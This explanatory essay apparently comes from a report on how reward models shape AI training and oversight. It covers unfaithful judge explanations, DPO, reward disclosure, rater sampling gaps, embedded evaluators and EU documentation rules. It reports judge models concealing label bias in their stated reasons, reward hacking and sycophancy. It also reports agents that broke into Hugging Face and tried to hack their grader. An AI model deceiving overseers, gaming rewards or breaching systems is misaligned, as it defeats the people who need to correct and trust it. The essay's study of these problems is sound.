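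A generative reward model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. This takes more computation than producing a single number, but it appears to supply the explanation that an ordinary reward model lacks. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features that determined the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

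Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six language models, including GPT-4o. Each model chose between two answers and gave a short reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts.

The labels changed many verdicts. With factual answers, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, in favour of the newer-dated answer. Its reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts shifted by 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention the date either. Two of the six models mentioned the date in about half of their reasons for factual answers, but hardly ever for creative texts. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which ran a similar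 test, found no mention of the labels in any condition.

These results may not carry over to the newest reward models. The six models are older and general-purpose, and the format they had to follow puts the choice before the reason, so they may have written the reason after deciding. A model that reasons at length first could rely more on what it writes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict ordinary chat models' answers from internal activity before the written reasoning began. For one model trained to reason, they could still partly predict the answer but had little success changing it by altering that activity, so the evidence that this model had already decided is weaker.

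Other research compares a model's reasons with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split experts' explanations into points and counted how many of them a model also raised. The best of 19 models matched about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better reply about equally often, but o3-mini's match with the experts' points was almost 50% lower.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models correctly preferred the second of two sets. The first set broke the limit and left out the product's name, and o3's evaluation identified both faults. The o3-mini evaluation credited the second set for its emojis and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading. If a reward model judged replies as o3-mini did, an agent could earn reward by claiming to meet a limit, whether or not it met it.

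Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model that earned its own reward only when its verdict was correct and its reasons matched the experts':

reward = match with human reasons × correctness of the verdict

When they rewarded only the verdict, the match with human reasons declined during training. With the combined reward, it rose from 25% to 37%. Agents trained with the resulting reward model also did better at creative writing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that sound reasons predicted how well RLHF would turn out, even after accounting for the accuracy of the verdicts. Written explanations from experts are expensive, so *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead checked whether a model's reasons were valid and supported its verdict, which doesn't require a human explanation for comparison.

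Better reasons are useful even if they don't describe how the model reached its verdict. But even when a model's reasons match those of human experts, they may not be what caused the score, and training a model to match them could just teach it to write what experts would write. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only the text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A researcher would have to change the length of the advertisements and see whether the verdict changed to find out whether o3 relied on the character limit.

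### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reward model altogether. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives an agent's final probabilities for a given reward. Solving that formula for the score gives

score = β × ln(final probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out when we compare replies A and B:

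score(A) − score(B) = β × [ln(final A / starting A) − ln(final B / starting B)]

The agent's probabilities therefore imply a reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made reply A four times as likely as before and reply B half as likely. A's implied reward is then higher than B's by 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, so a rater should prefer A about 55% of the time. DPO adjusts the agent directly until these predictions fit the raters' choices.

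This saves the developer from training a reward model and from generating and scoring new replies. It doesn't reduce the number of comparisons people have to make for a given dataset. Without a reward model, the developer also loses RLHF's main way of extending human judgement, which is to apply the raters' preferences to replies they never saw.

Anyone with the starting model and the finished agent can calculate the implied score of any reply, but that score only measures how training changed the agent. If training made the agent more likely to flatter users, the implied reward for flattery is high by definition, whether or not raters wanted flattery. A developer with a separate reward model could check whether it gave flattery high scores, or use it to train a second agent. DPO therefore doesn't fit Leike and colleagues' first premise, that developers learn the reward separately from the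 policy.

Developers can still examine the comparisons, as Bhalla and colleagues did with Dolci before training a model on it with DPO. They can also apply reward shaping to the implied reward once they find an unwanted trait in the data.

### What developers disclose about the mix

In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added together rule-based rewards for reasoning, learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a reward for keeping to one language. It used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

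That stage raised R1's scores on tests of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while its maths scores barely changed. The Arena-Hard gain may partly reflect training for the test, since DeepSeek-V3 had compared the 66,000 pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. DeepSeek's list of releases includes R1, several smaller models and data samples, but no reward models, so outsiders can read how DeepSeek combined its rewards but can't rerun the learned ones.

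OpenAI has disclosed less about its mix of rewards. Its account of GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, named several rewards but not their weights. In 2023, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* predicted that companies would start drawing rewards from users' behaviour, such as closing the page or asking for another reply.

Research from two Chinese developers in 2026 gives some idea of where practice may be heading. Wang and colleagues, including members of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Lai and colleagues, including researchers at StepFun, both worked on reward models that give reasons for their verdicts. Lai and colleagues write that developers still train and test such models only on the verdicts. Neither group's results show which rewards the companies used to train their products.

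When a program can check the answer, developers can have both fast training and a reward that people can understand. For other tasks, written criteria save most of the human time that a learned reward model saves, and people can read what the reward is meant to favor. But a neural network still grades replies against the criteria.

| Source of reward | Human time | What people can read | Main weakness |
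|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | A judgement for every behaviour | The person's stated reasons | Can't keep pace with training |
| Learned reward model | Thousands of comparisons | Scores without reasons | The agent exploits its errors |
| Automatic check | Finding problems and writing tests | The whole rule | Covers few kinds of task and can have loopholes |
| Principles behind a reward model | Writing about ten principles | The principles, but not how the network applies them | The agent exploits the network's errors |
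| Rules or rubrics graded directly | Writing criteria and testing the grader | Criteria, weights and each mark | Grading errors and missing criteria |
| Reward model that gives reasons | Comparisons, sometimes with explanations | A stated reason for each verdict | The reason may not be the cause |
| Direct preference optimisation | The same comparisons as a reward model | The comparisons and the agent | No separate reward to test |

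## What the trade-off means for oversight

Oversight is people's ability to notice, understand and correct what an AI system does or is being trained to do. With a reward model, people can apply corrections more easily, but they see much less of the agent's behaviour. Outsiders depend on what the developer agrees to show them.

### Behaviour that nobody happens to see

A trainer who watches an agent throughout training can notice problems they weren't asked to look for. Someone rewarding a Tetris agent after each key press, for example, would probably notice if it found a bug in the game. Raters in RLHF have far fewer chances to notice such problems. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the game or simulation.

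Suppose an Atari agent exploits a bug in one clip in 10,000. Over the 2 million clips in a full run, it does so about 200 times. A set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 clips, so if the clips are a random sample, raters will see the bug once on average, and they have a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the bug appears in only one clip in 100,000, that chance rises to 90%.

However, the researchers mostly sent raters pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, rather than a random sample. If all the models wrongly gave the same trick a high score, raters were less likely to see it. Raters also saw fewer clips as training went on, so they had less chance of catching a habit the agent developed late.

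A rater who noticed something odd had nowhere to write it down. If a clip was too strange to compare with the other one, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

The gap in human oversight can be even larger with language models. In the InstructGPT recipe, raters finished their comparisons before reinforcement learning began, so nobody had to read any of the replies the agent wrote during that stage.

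Developers can make up for some of this by reading replies at random. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in one in 1,000 replies, someone has to read about 3,000 replies, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. For a problem in one in 100,000 replies, it takes about 300,000 replies and 5,000 hours. Random reading therefore finds common problems quickly, but not rare ones. An automatic search can cover every reply, but someone usually has to specify what to look for.

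### Whether cheaper feedback means better oversight

Christiano and colleagues argue that because people judge only a small share of the agent's behaviour, human oversight is cheap enough to use with the most advanced reinforcement learning systems.

According to this argument, nobody would have watched the other 99% of the agent's behaviour anyway. Without a reward model, the developer would have trained the agent on the game's score or a hand-written rule, and people might not have judged any of its behaviour. Even a person paid to score all 50 million steps would have stopped concentrating long before the end.

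This is a good argument about how people tell an agent what they want, even for a task such as the backflip. But oversight also requires people to notice what the agent actually does, and spending less time on feedback helps with that only if the developer uses some of the saved time to check the agent's behavior.

A reward model also makes it easier to act on a problem once someone has found it. The developer can change the reward, and the new reward applies to every reply the agent is trained on from then on. With live raters, the developer would have to explain the new standard to each person and hope they all applied it the same way. But changing the reward doesn't erase what the agent has already learned, and goblins still turned up in GPT-5.5's replies after OpenAI had removed the reward that favoured them.

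The reward model can also become outdated. Lambert and colleagues point out that human preferences keep changing, while reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards. A frozen reward model still reflects the preferences that raters had when they made the comparisons.

Leike and colleagues proposed that other AI systems, trained in the same way, should help people judge tasks that are too hard to judge alone. Someone judging a long novel, for example, could ask one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the prose. People could then judge work they could never read in full, but they would depend on the assistants to mention anything strange, and the assistants would have learned from their own reward models.

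Leike and colleagues also considered how developers could establish trust in a trained agent, for instance through testing and interpretability research. They hoped to produce evidence that would convince a third party. How convincing that evidence can be depends partly on what the third party is allowed to examine.

### What an outsider can conclude

An outside evaluator might notice a chatbot talking users out of cancelling their subscriptions. With access only to the chatbot, the evaluator can measure how often this happens and identify which requests trigger it. This would show that the problem exists, but not that the company's training rewarded it, because the chatbot might have picked up the habit from customer-service conversations in the text it first learned from.

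An evaluator who has the preference data can check whether raters favoured replies that discourage cancelling. If 12% of the chosen replies do this, compared with 4% of the rejected ones, training probably encouraged the habit. The raters may have had a good reason, such as liking replies that mentioned a cheaper plan. The evaluator still can't tell from the data how strongly the company's own reward model favours the habit.

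If the evaluator can also run the reward model, they can score several hundred replies with and without the discouraging sentence. A higher average with the sentence would show that the reward model gives it credit, whatever the company intended. To work out how much this affected the chatbot, the evaluator would also need the rest of the training records, and even those would not establish the chatbot's motive.

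Developers rarely give outsiders this much. DeepSeek's release of R1 didn't, and neither did OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, two leading developers promised outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would help assess the alignment of both finished models and "training pipelines and processes". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Amodei's commitment ought to cover rewards, since they are part of the training pipeline, but it doesn't mention them.

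Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why outside evaluators need access to more than a finished model. They had often tested only the final version, shortly before release. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for signs of deception, argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to Amodei, those agents also tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them.

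Anthropic moved first, in October, when it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Reward models are not on that list, so METR appears free to examine them. Anthropic also says evaluators need access to information about how it trained its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

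METR may not be able to publish everything it sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of something too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. If METR found a fault in a reward model, readers might likewise learn that the fault existed but have to take METR's word for the rest.

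OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the ways people align and control them, which is partly a question about rewards. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model and its outputs from training.

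According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers relevant code and datasets and the results of training runs, including the available written reasoning and rewards. With recorded rewards, Apollo could make the kind of comparison that led OpenAI to the goblin reward. To edit the outputs and score them again, it would need a working copy of whatever produced the rewards. The article does not mention reward models among these materials, though the relevant code might include them.

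An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is useful to Apollo only if training has left it honest. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI expects that enough reward pressure on the CoT would make it a worse guide to misbehaviour, so it aims to keep its graders from scoring it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which graders saw the CoT anyway.

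OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not just because a finding would look bad. Apollo can't publish something an employee said in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a reward had an odd side effect, Apollo would have to find the effect in the data or ask OpenAI to confirm it.

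In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than Altman promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not determine whether the models can act against users.

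Apollo Research acknowledges that a close inspection of the later stages of training requires companies to share some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. It argues that outside specialists are worth that risk because they can develop expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it at several companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters could compromise the evaluators' independence.

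### What the law asks developers to describe

These arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". They include the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (European Union, 2024).

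A thermostat's developer could answer that last point in one line, but it is much harder to give a truthful and useful answer for an agent trained with RLHF.

The developer could write that the model is designed to give helpful, honest and safe replies. This states the intention, which may be enough because the annex asks what the model is *designed* to optimise for. But OpenAI could have written the same sentence about GPT-4o both before and after the update that made it flatter users.

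A more exact answer would be that training raised the score from a particular reward model, minus a KL penalty of a stated strength. The developer could add who made the comparisons, what instructions they had, which language model the reward model started from and how much its score counted relative to other rewards. An auditor with enough access could check all of this, but a regulator who read it still couldn't tell whether the reward model would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

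The annex also requires an explanation of "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" could mean settings such as the strength of the KL penalty, which a developer can explain, or the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can say what most of those do.

The most useful answer would combine the exact description with test results. A developer could report how much the score changes when a reply becomes longer, more flattering or more confident while its content stays the same. It could also report how well its explanations predict scores on new replies. An honest developer would have to acknowledge large gaps in those explanations.

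The description can also go out of date. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping their documentation current (European Commission, 2025, transparency chapter). To describe a reward model accurately, a developer that updates it during training has to specify which version the description covers.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers must give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public therefore doesn't automatically see it. A regulator also can't score an edited reply with only a description of the reward model.

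California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act also deal with the safety of the most advanced models. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, which could undermine the aims of both state laws and the EU's. Requiring developers to describe training in writing is of limited use if nobody can check the description against the training itself.

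Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that future legislation include embedded evaluators, along with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. For reward models, the value of such a law would depend on whether evaluators could run the models on replies they chose themselves and publish the results.
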